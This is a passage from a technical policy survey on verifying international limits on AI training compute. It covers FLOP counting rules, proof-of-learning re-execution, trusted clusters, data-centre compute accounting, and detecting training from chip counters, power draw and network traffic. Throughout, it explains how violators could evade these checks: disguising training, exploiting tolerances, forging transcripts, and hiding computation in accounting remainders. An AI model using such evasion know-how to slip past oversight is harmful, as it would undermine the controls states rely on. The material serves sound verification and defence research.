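| Writing publicly accessible synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted |
| Reinforcement-learning attempts | Counted under the general rule | Counted |
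| Merging several trained models | All the training behind them | Any shared base once, plus the separate training of each |
| Training the model that a new one imitates | Not counted | Not counted |
| Operations in different number formats | All count equally | All count equally |

Both exclude failed and exploratory runs. The guidelines exclude them because such runs help the final model only through what people learn from them. A developer could therefore use 10^25 FLOP looking for a better training method and then declare a final run of 9×10^23 FLOP. Under a treaty, each exploratory run would still have to stay below the limit, but this counting rule does not restrict their total.

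Generating synthetic data can take more computation than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. In an example from the guidelines, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, and the computation for all 100 counts. If the same model generates the samples and trains on them, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, so the formula 6 × P × D gives less than a quarter of the total. Erben and colleagues exclude reusable synthetic data, partly because an auditor can't easily tell which model generated it or how much the developer discarded, but they acknowledge that the AI Act includes synthetic data in what must be counted.

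In reinforcement learning, generating the model's own attempts at a task can take nearly all of the computation. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation.

Developers often start from an existing model. The European Commission counts the computation used to train any weights they reuse, so they need to know the original total, which the first developer may not have published. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose counting only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe only pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% more computation, and that remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be very burdensome. They also report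 that post-training methods can improve a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20 would.

Their argument about size is weaker now. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on post-training, which they say they wouldn't have expected a year earlier. Another option is a separate limit for further training, as in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a California bill that also had one, at 3×10^25 FLOP, but the governor vetoed the bill. A separate limit has to apply to the sum of all further training, or a developer could stay under it by splitting the training into stages.

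The rule for counting merged models can change the total by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Under the guidelines, the result counts as 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because they doubt that the combination creates new abilities. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide computation.

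In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Neither set of rules counts the computation used to train the teacher, though Erben and colleagues count what the teacher uses to guide the student during training. A small student may therefore have a low official total even though it could not exist without a much larger run. Under a worldwide ban, the teacher would also need to be legal, but many models trained before the agreement would still be available as teachers.

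Both documents count every operation equally, whatever its number format. But Erben and colleagues also suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16 for models with one-bit parameters. They derive this figure from energy savings, which don't reduce the number of operations. If regulators used it to apply a limit, developers could train such models with about 38 times as many operations before reaching that limit. A rule should also cover integer arithmetic, as the revoked US executive order did, because a limit on floating-point operations alone would miss it.

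### One project under several counting rules

Suppose a limit of 10^25 FLOP applies to a developer who has done the following:

- pre-trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens (7.2×10^24 FLOP)
- used the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to write 2.5 trillion tokens of training data, and kept a tenth of them (2×10^24)
- improved the new model by reinforcement learning (10^24)
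- carried out failed and exploratory runs (2×10^24)

| Counting rule | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler, pre-training only | 7.2×10^24 FLOP | Below the limit |
| Erben and colleagues | 8.2×10^24 FLOP | Below the limit |
| European Commission, if the written data stays private | 1.02×10^25 FLOP | Above the limit |
| European Commission, if the data is publicly accessible | 8.2×10^24 FLOP | Below the limit |
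| All four items | 1.22×10^25 FLOP | Above the limit |
| Aguirre's definition, which adds the training of the older model | At least 4.6×10^25 FLOP | Above the limit |

Publishing the synthetic data brings the project under the limit without changing the model. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. The exemption is sensible for a company that collects text from the internet, but a treaty would need to exclude data that the developer generated itself from the exemption.

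The guidelines also accept any method that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report the private-data version of this project as 8×10^24 FLOP and stay within the margin. If a treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP copied this tolerance, an inspector could be confident that a run was within the limit only if it was declared at less than about 7.7×10^23 FLOP.

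Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. They argue that this hardly matters when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The exemption is reasonable when exceeding the threshold means more paperwork, but a state accused of breaking a treaty would contest every item.

### Is total computation a good proxy for danger?

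Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters), which easily outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion). Better data and training methods explain much of this, and a threshold on computation measures neither. Hooker adds that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that vague definitions of FLOP invite manipulation. The Commission's guidelines, published a year later, partly address the problem of vague definitions.

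She compares the models' parameters, but the gap in computation is smaller. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the model formula, Llama-3 8B took about 7×10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B about 4×10^24, so Falcon used about five times as much computation with 22 times as many parameters. This still supports her argument, because the limit of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues would have banned Falcon 180B but allowed Llama-3 8B, the better model.

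Heim and Koessler accept that computation is only a "very crude proxy for risk", partly because capabilities are only loosely linked to risk. They defend thresholds as an initial filter that picks out the models regulators should examine more closely. Computation suits this purpose because it is cheap to measure and can be estimated before training. They compare this approach to that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats thresholds as an imprecise way to select models for evaluation and reporting.

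When a compute threshold is used as a filter, its mistakes have fairly minor consequences. A harmless model above the threshold goes through some unnecessary tests. Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act lets the authorities classify a dangerous model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

This defence doesn't extend to a ban. Heim and Koessler argue that computation alone should generally not determine which safety measures a model needs. They allow precautionary measures based on it, provided regulators can remove any that turn out to be unnecessary. But a ban can't be corrected this way, because nobody can test a model that was never trained. Supporters of a training limit, who fear that tests would come too late, have to accept that it will stop some harmless models. They also need other protection against dangerous models below the limit.

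Such models could become more common as developers use more computation after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could match models above it if users let it compute for longer before answering. The gains have limits, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might benefit little from most of a 100,000-fold increase in this computation. This computation is hard to include in the total because it depends on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same gap and adds that distillation and the reuse of existing models can give developers comparable capabilities with much less training computation.

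Hooker recommends adjusting the threshold each year to the range of models released and combining it with other measures of risk. Erben and colleagues suggest targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced models, for example by setting the threshold at a tenth of the computation used in the largest known run, which would also keep the regulator's workload manageable. Kumar and Manning project that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 of them will have passed 10^26. A moving threshold is suitable for selecting which models to scrutinize, but a training limit that rose with the largest known run would not restrain any developer.

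## Checking that a declared run is what it is said to be

Both ways of estimating a run's computation rely on figures from the inspected party. To test them, an inspector needs records that a developer can't easily fake and a way to compare those records with what the chips did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a scheme for doing this, which later researchers have built on. (Chinchilla is a language model trained with about 5.8×10^23 FLOP.) Under this scheme, chips record traces of a model's weights during training, and the developer keeps a full record of the run. Inspectors collect the traces from a random sample of chips. Trusted machines then repeat parts of the run to check whether this produces the recorded weights.

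### Fingerprints and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a large unknown file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash. An inspector who has only the hash therefore can't read the file, but can check later whether a file the developer hands over is the original.

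A developer who hands over a hash in advance can keep the hashed data secret but can no longer change it unnoticed. This is called a commitment. To commit to thousands of files at once, the developer hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The developer can later reveal any one file and prove it was in the set without revealing the others.

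Hashes only test whether two files are identical. If a repeated calculation differs from the original even only in the last decimal place, its hash will be entirely different. Inspectors can use hashes to confirm that the developer has supplied the original files, but they have to compare recalculated weights with the recorded ones number by number.

### From the chip to the training transcript

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, called a shard. Shavit's scheme uses these shards as follows:

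1. At random moments, on average once every ten days in his example, a chip's built-in software (its firmware) briefly pauses the chip. It copies the shard to the developer's storage and saves the shard's hash where the developer can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript of every run. This contains the code and settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals.
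3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of everything the developer owns. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer identifies the run that the shard came from and commits to its transcript.
5. Trusted machines load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and compare the result with the recorded weights, including the shard from the chip.
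6. If the transcript passes, the inspector can use it to calculate the run's total computation and compare this with the limit.

The recording times in step 1 have to be random, or the developer could swap in other weights just before each recording. Small runs need transcripts too, because a single shard doesn't show how large its run was. Developers also have to start each run from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short declared number, the seed. Otherwise they could report one long run as several short ones, each below the limit and starting where the last one stopped.

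Shavit presents the scheme as a design with unsolved problems. The firmware has to find the weights in a chip's memory, and it cannot easily tell whether a chip is training a network or simulating the climate, so some chips would need an exemption. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Even when a chip has them, a state with unlimited physical access to it can probably defeat them. Most such attacks leave visible damage, so Shavit wants inspectors to examine chips in person.

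### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates how many chip inspections would give a 90% chance of finding at least one incriminating shard within 30 days of the end of a forbidden run. On his assumptions, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 7,600 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 H100s and about 760,000 for a world stock of 10 million. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the worldwide number falls to about 760.

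He also estimates how many inspectors this would require. To find runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Finding runs of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors.

These figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, since shards recorded before a run passes the limit aren't evidence of a violation. Catching smaller violations would take more inspections. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers a violator's chance of being detected by less than 5%, because the inspectors keep coming back. The greater weakness is that a large site can complete 10^24 FLOP within days, so the inspectors may well arrive after the model is finished. Shavit suggests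 sampling continuously and setting the target at a fraction of the limit, which would also take more inspections.

### How many segments to re-execute

Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the trusted machines repeat only a random sample of segments, the stretches between checkpoints. If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector draws n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

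1 − (1 − f)^n

Each draw has a 1 − f chance of landing on an honest segment, and the inspector misses the deception only if all n draws land on honest segments. With f = 1% and n = 300, the chance of missing it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of catching it is about 95%.

The number of draws doesn't depend on the length of the run. If the developer divides a run of 9×10^23 FLOP into 10,000 equal segments, 300 of them contain 3% of the computation, or 2.7×10^22 FLOP. A trusted cluster of 100 H100s at 50% utilisation could repeat them in about six days. But Shavit notes that each checkpoint may take up terabytes, so the developer would have to store 10,000 terabytes or more. With fewer checkpoints the segments are longer, and 300 of them make up a larger share of the run.

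The result also depends heavily on f. If 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 draws have a 26% chance of including one, and if one segment in 10,000 is false, the chance is 3%. The formula also assumes that the developer commits to every segment before learning which ones the inspector will draw. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) meets this condition by choosing segments with a random number generated only after the commitment.

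The formula also assumes that re-executing a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. Honest segments can also fail. If one in 1,000 does, an honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at the IAEA's typical 1% would require that no more than about one honest segment in 30,000 fail. Inspectors could relax this requirement by repeating a suspicious segment on other machines before accusing anyone.

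### Proof of learning and proof of training data

Re-execution of sampled segments comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposed a way for developers to show that they did the computation behind a model, for example in an ownership dispute. The protocol was designed to stop impostors from claiming a model with less work than honest training requires, not to check compliance with training limits. Researchers later found ways to forge the records that early protocols accepted.

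A state that breaks a treaty is harder to catch than an impostor, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use twice the computation of the forbidden run to hide that run. Shavit therefore asked for proof that a transcript is the original one, but knew of no provably secure method.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses part of this problem, namely how a developer can prove which data went into a model. In its method, the developer derives the random seed for training from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one item changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. This makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that would produce the same model.

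They also found that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar new text, and that this advantage fades as training continues. By testing each checkpoint on 1% of the data, an inspector can check whether the developer used each portion at the point recorded in the transcript. In their experiments, the test could identify a segment from which they had secretly left out 5% of the data.

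The test can't find secret additional data, because the inspector doesn't know what to look for. Re-executing a segment that used the data reveals it, and large additions also cause unusually big changes between checkpoints. But Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. Such an addition hardly changes the total computation, so missing it matters less for a training limit than for finding stolen text or a hidden backdoor. The method has a more serious gap in reinforcement learning, because a developer can't commit in advance to data that the model has yet to generate. As developers put more computation into post-training, the method covers less of their training.

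Newer protocols try to make re-execution harder to cheat. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients, the adjustments calculated at a training step, instead of weights. They set the allowed difference by measuring how much gradients varied when honest training was run on ten types of chip. Their check caught every shortcut they tried, including skipping a tenth of each batch of data.

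They also simulated a cheat who knows the tolerance and makes the largest malicious change that will pass. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the cheat changed the chosen output in 86% of attempts when nobody checked the training, and in none when the change had to stay within the tolerance.

Nguyen and colleagues found that statistics about the gradients could not replace re-execution. None of the statistical detectors they tried distinguished a forged run that copied genuine statistics from an honest one, and only re-execution exposed the forgery.

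*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reports one of the lower compute requirements for re-execution. Of the attacks it tested, the only one that ever succeeded was training part of the run and faking the rest.

| Protocol | Largest model tested | Cost of checking | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters; attacks on 124 million | 1.3% of training computation, before any re-execution | Misses small additions of data |
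| *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* | Not compared here | 6.1% of training time | Partial faking sometimes succeeds |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion parameters, mostly with only a small part of them in training | 14.3% on top of training | No tested attack missed; up to 1.1% of honest intervals rejected |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times a full retraining, mostly for the checker's own reference run | Up to 4.4% of honest runs rejected |

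None of these tests comes close to the size of a frontier run, so the error rates at that scale are unknown. The main experiment of Choi and colleagues used about 6.5×10^18 FLOP by the model formula, about 1/150,000 of the strictest proposed limit.

The audit behind the 14.3% in the table also gives less certainty than a treaty would need. It divides a run of a million steps into 500 intervals, of which the auditors re-execute 25. If five intervals are false, the auditors have a 23% chance of picking at least one of them. Su and colleagues make up for this with a deposit that the developer loses if caught, set high enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that wants a forbidden model badly enough may accept the loss.

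### Why honest re-execution gives different numbers

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round whatever doesn't fit, so the order of a calculation can change its result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the 16-bit numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two and then the 1 gives 1. But if a chip first adds the 1 to −65,504, it has to round the answer, −65,503, back to −65,504 because the format can't represent it, and the total is 0.

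Different chips add numbers in different orders. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices. To do this, one generation of Nvidia chips adds 16 products in two stages, while the next adds them all at once and keeps an extra bit. Badash and colleagues found a four-term sum that comes to 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.002 on its A100. Software can also change the order on a single chip.

Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences between the original run and the inspector's repeat build up. The inspector has to accept some difference in the weights, and a cheating developer can exploit that margin. Su and colleagues measured how the margin grows when the check compares weights by their overall distance, as older protocols do. On their 4-billion-parameter model, no malicious change succeeded when the check covered one step at a time, but 31% succeeded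 with 400 steps between checkpoints, and all succeeded with 2,000. Their gradient check still blocked every attack at 2,000 steps, which lets a developer store far fewer checkpoints.

Developers and inspectors could remove the differences instead of setting a better tolerance. *Verde* (2025) describes a software library that fixes the order of operations so that different types of GPU (the processors used for AI) give identical results to the last bit. Training a one-billion-parameter model with it takes about 60% more computing time. The developer must use the library during the original run, so a 65-day frontier run with the same overhead would take 104 days. Badash and colleagues describe an earlier alternative, in which the developer rounds intermediate results and records the rounding decisions, but the records need a lot of storage.

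Their own method leaves the original run unchanged. They worked out how several Nvidia chips round and add, and wrote a program that imitates them on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' bit for bit in 100,000 random matrix multiplications. An inspector only needs to know which type of chip the developer used. The program is slow, though, and doesn't yet reproduce a complete model or cover other manufacturers' chips. If researchers can extend it to a whole training step, inspectors could treat any difference as evidence of a false record, leaving no margin for cheating.

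### Checking without revealing weights, data or code

Choi and colleagues assume that the inspector may see everything and will keep it safe, but rival governments won't accept that arrangement. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips with no outside connection and no permanent storage. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could guard it together. The inspector supplies the hashes, and the inspected party brings the files. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and outputs only "pass" or "fail". It can then run other agreed checks, such as whether the run's total compute was below the limit.

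Even yes-or-no answers can expose secrets if the inspector can choose the questions. Asking whether a total is below 10^24, then below 5×10^23, and so on would soon reveal the figure, so both sides have to approve the programs beforehand. Both also have to trust the chips in the cluster, which is difficult when one side's companies designed them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues say trusted clusters still have to be built, as do tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution. But a trusted cluster needs no new mathematics and could be small, so it's probably the most realistic option for an early agreement.

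Another option is confidential computing, a set of security features that isolate a calculation inside a chip and let the chip certify which program it ran. Some current AI chips have these features, which slow the work much less than cryptographic proofs do. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and Su and colleagues cite recent research showing weaknesses in protected AI workloads.

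Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. In principle, they would remove the need to trust any hardware. In 2023, Shavit considered them too inefficient for long training runs, and three years later Su and colleagues still describe them as computationally demanding and hard to use for routine training of large models.

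### Undeclared training

Suppose a developer owns 20,000 chips and declares a run on half of them. If the transcript is authentic and every segment passes re-execution, the inspector knows that the declared computation leads to the declared model, but the other 10,000 chips could have been training anything. Re-execution also doesn't show how long the original run took, so a developer could overstate the time and hide a second run on the same chips.

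The records on the chips would partly close this gap, because a shard from an undeclared run has no matching transcript. Without such chips, an inspector has to account for all the computing time at the site another way, such as from records of network traffic between chips. Neither approach helps with chips that are exempt from monitoring or missing from the register.

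## Accounting for all the computing time in a known data centre

Compute accounting extends the inspector's check from declared runs to everything else at the site, using a balance for the whole data centre:

chips × speed × time = declared training + declared inference + other work + idle time + unexplained remainder

The left side is everything the chips could have computed in the period. The inspected party reports the first four entries on the right, and the inspector checks them with instruments and samples. As in nuclear material accountancy, the remainder may be harmless error or a violation. A forbidden run could also be hidden in any entry the inspector has not checked.

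### The limit sets the accuracy

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10^26 FLOP in a 30-day month. The account for the month might look like this:

| Entry | Share | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 50% | 5.2×10^25 FLOP |
| Declared inference | 40% | 4.1×10^25 FLOP |
| Other work | 8% | 8×10^24 FLOP |
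| Unexplained | 2% | 2×10^24 FLOP |

An error of 2% would be respectable in most kinds of bookkeeping. Here it leaves room for a run twice as large as the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP. It is also a fifth of a 10^25 limit. The accuracy an inspector needs therefore depends on the limit that the negotiators choose:

| Limit | Largest remainder that rules out a violation, over a month | Over a year |
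|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1% | 0.08% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 0.8% |
| 10^27 FLOP | Any, since the whole site would need almost ten months | 79% |

The yearly figures matter because a violator can spread a run over many months, and systematic errors in the meters don't average out over that time.

The example has no entry for idle time because it counts operations at the speed the chips achieved. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 2.6×10^26 FLOP a month, and the inspector has to judge whether the missing 60% was really lost to waiting. If the operator could have achieved 42% utilisation but reports 40%, the difference is 5×10^24 FLOP a month, more than the whole unexplained remainder. Baker and colleagues say that researchers can't yet estimate the best achievable utilisation of a given workload well enough.

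### The available instruments

No single instrument can fill in every entry.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it can't tell apart | Who has to trust it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters in the chip | Utilisation, memory use, power, temperature | Real readings and forged ones | The inspector, who depends on the operator's software | Already in Nvidia chips, but not protected from forgery |
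| Attestation by the chip | Which program ran | A sound chip and one with a hidden flaw | Both sides, including the chip's supplier | Partly available, but not secure against states |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Data entering and leaving each chip | Depends on the rules programmed into them | Both sides, after joint vetting | Early design |
| Power meters | Energy use and its rhythm | A lot of cheap computation and a little expensive computation | The inspector, who owns the meter | Laboratory tests and simulations |
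| Recorders on network cables | Hashes of traffic in and out | An idle chip and one whose results stay inside | Each side trusts only its own processors | Design |
| Re-executed inference | Whether the declared model produced an output | A new calculation and a copied result | Both sides trust the cluster that repeats the work | Prototypes |
| Memory checks | Whether agreed data fill the memory | Permitted and forbidden work between checks | The inspector, who needs a correct inventory of memory | No robust demonstration |

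A 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, a US policy organisation, recommends that government and industry set up a consortium to build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. Until someone builds such a site, inspectors won't know how these instruments perform together at full scale.

### Counters and security features inside the chip

Nvidia chips report their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data transfers, and reading these signals doesn't slow the work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine such signals, recorded once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. It classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the windows that contained no training. If all 100,000 chips at the example site were doing inference,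 one round of checks at that error rate would flag about 3,000 of them.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also invented ways to disguise training and then improved the classifier. The classifier could recognise every disguise after training on examples of it. When the disguises were new and designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked, it detected between 43% and 87% of runs. For runs that used several chips, it detected at least 99.6%, even when the disguise was new. This is encouraging for a training limit because a large run needs many chips, but their largest tests used eight.

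They argue that energy measurements favour the inspector in the long run, because training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, and no disguise can change that. But an inspector can use this difference only if they know how many tokens the chips processed, because training on a given number of tokens uses about as much energy as serving three times as many to customers.

The method assumes that the readings are genuine, but the operator's software reads the counters. Rahman and Tajdari say a treaty would require chips that protect the readings from alteration, sign them before sending them to the inspector, and refuse to start altered monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that such protected readings don't yet exist.

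A chip could also use confidential computing to attest to the program it ran. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. This would require suppliers that both sides trust and a way to scan a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design.

In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a different arrangement called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A processor that both sides can audit would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and check the chip's data traffic against agreed rules. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a later version could use compute accounting to prove that a chip did not perform certain operations, but the framework is still at an early design stage. Baker and colleagues expect that engineers could fit some devices of this kind to existing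 chips, but that the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip.

### Recognising training from electricity use

An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the electricity that a chip draws. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

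Training stands out mainly because of the optimiser update, when the chip changes the weights at the end of each step. Moving data to and from memory limits the speed of this update, so the chip briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, and their classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having been trained on that disguise. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates with inference, only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

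Inspected parties may object that a probe reveals too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. But their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings per second, so the two sides could agree on a slower meter, which should reveal less.

A classifier trained on known examples may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) therefore recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency were typical, 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000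 false alarms an hour.

The monitor depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If the recording omits a type of declared work entirely, the monitor raises constant alarms and the inspector can see that something is wrong. A recording that contains training is more dangerous because the fault can go unnoticed. When training made up about 5% of the data used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one type of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms. A test with ordinary training didn't expose the fault, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of that training. The inspector therefore needs other proof of what the chips were doing during the recording, such as re-execution.

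A meter for a whole building is easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. With simulated data and a 1% false alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes.

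The best disguise found varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a day, the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%. However, other machinery with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms, and nobody has tested this detection method at a real site.

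The simulation also treats small training runs as normal background. The main job takes 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and the method classifies that job as training or inference. In both cases, several small training runs together use 5% of the power. At the example site, 5% of a month's computation is 5×10^24 FLOP. The method could therefore show that a site is using most of its chips for training, but it wouldn't confirm compliance with a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

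| Test | Signal | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, one small model | At least 99.9% of training detected | The same, but with no disguise designed against this monitor |
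| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a building | At least 96% of training detected | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |

### How much computation a power meter can rule out

Recognising a training run is a different task from measuring how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how many hidden operations could fit within a given electricity reading. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work ran.

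The energy used in a period is the energy of the declared operations, plus that of any hidden operations, plus overheads such as cooling. The meter shows only the total. The energy of one operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the location of the data and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. An inspector has to accept any reading that honest but inefficient work could explain. An operator who does the declared work efficiently can use the energy saved for something else. As a share of the site's peak capacity, the hidden work can be at most

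(h × (r_high − r_low) + s) / r_hidden

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work occupies, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation, and s is the uncertainty in the overheads, per operation of capacity.

Suppose the declared work occupies 40% of capacity and uses between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy per operation, hidden work uses 0.5, and the overheads are known exactly. Hidden work could then take up to 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 16% of capacity. At the example site this is 4×10^25 FLOP a month, about as much as all the declared inference. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the maximum is the lower of the energy limit and the time limit.

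Kimpson and colleagues estimate from measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips that hidden work could reach 116% of capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. They found a schedule that hides at least 41% without changing the total energy used. The maximum falls to 5.9% in the most favourable case, where the inspector can rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions and the operator accepts further restrictions.

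If the same shares applied to the example site, 1.5×10^25 FLOP a month would still be unexplained in the best case, which is 15 times the strictest limit. At that rate, a violator would need more than five years to accumulate 10^27 FLOP, so power meter readings could be useful evidence under the highest proposed limits. With 41% hidden, the violator would need less than ten months.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the classes

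Kimpson counts a stretch of activity as training only if it contains a complete optimiser update. This works for pre-training, where updates come at regular intervals, but in reinforcement learning the chips run inference while the model generates its attempts.

Even a classifier that made no mistakes could therefore understate the size of the run. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, 90% of it to generate attempts. If separate chips generate the attempts, the classifier will count 9×10^23 FLOP as inference and only 10^23 FLOP as training, which is exactly the post-training limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

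The inspector would have to ask which model produced the outputs and where they went. Reinforcement learning changes the model repeatedly, so most of its outputs shouldn't match those of a fixed, declared model.

### Recording the traffic in and out

A developer who trains a model in secret eventually needs to get the model, or its outputs, out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It would handle each packet of data as follows:

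1. The gateway overwrites parts of the packet's header that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers.
2. It sends packets on at controlled times, so that delays can't carry a message either.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspector.
4. The inspected party stores the contents. If the inspector later asks about a hash, the original data go to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work explains them.

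Each side's device commits to a random number before either device reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. Passive optical splitters, which copy a light signal without a computer chip, let the inspected party see everything the inspector receives. Neither government has to trust a processor supplied by the other, which avoids one of the hardest problems with security features inside chips.

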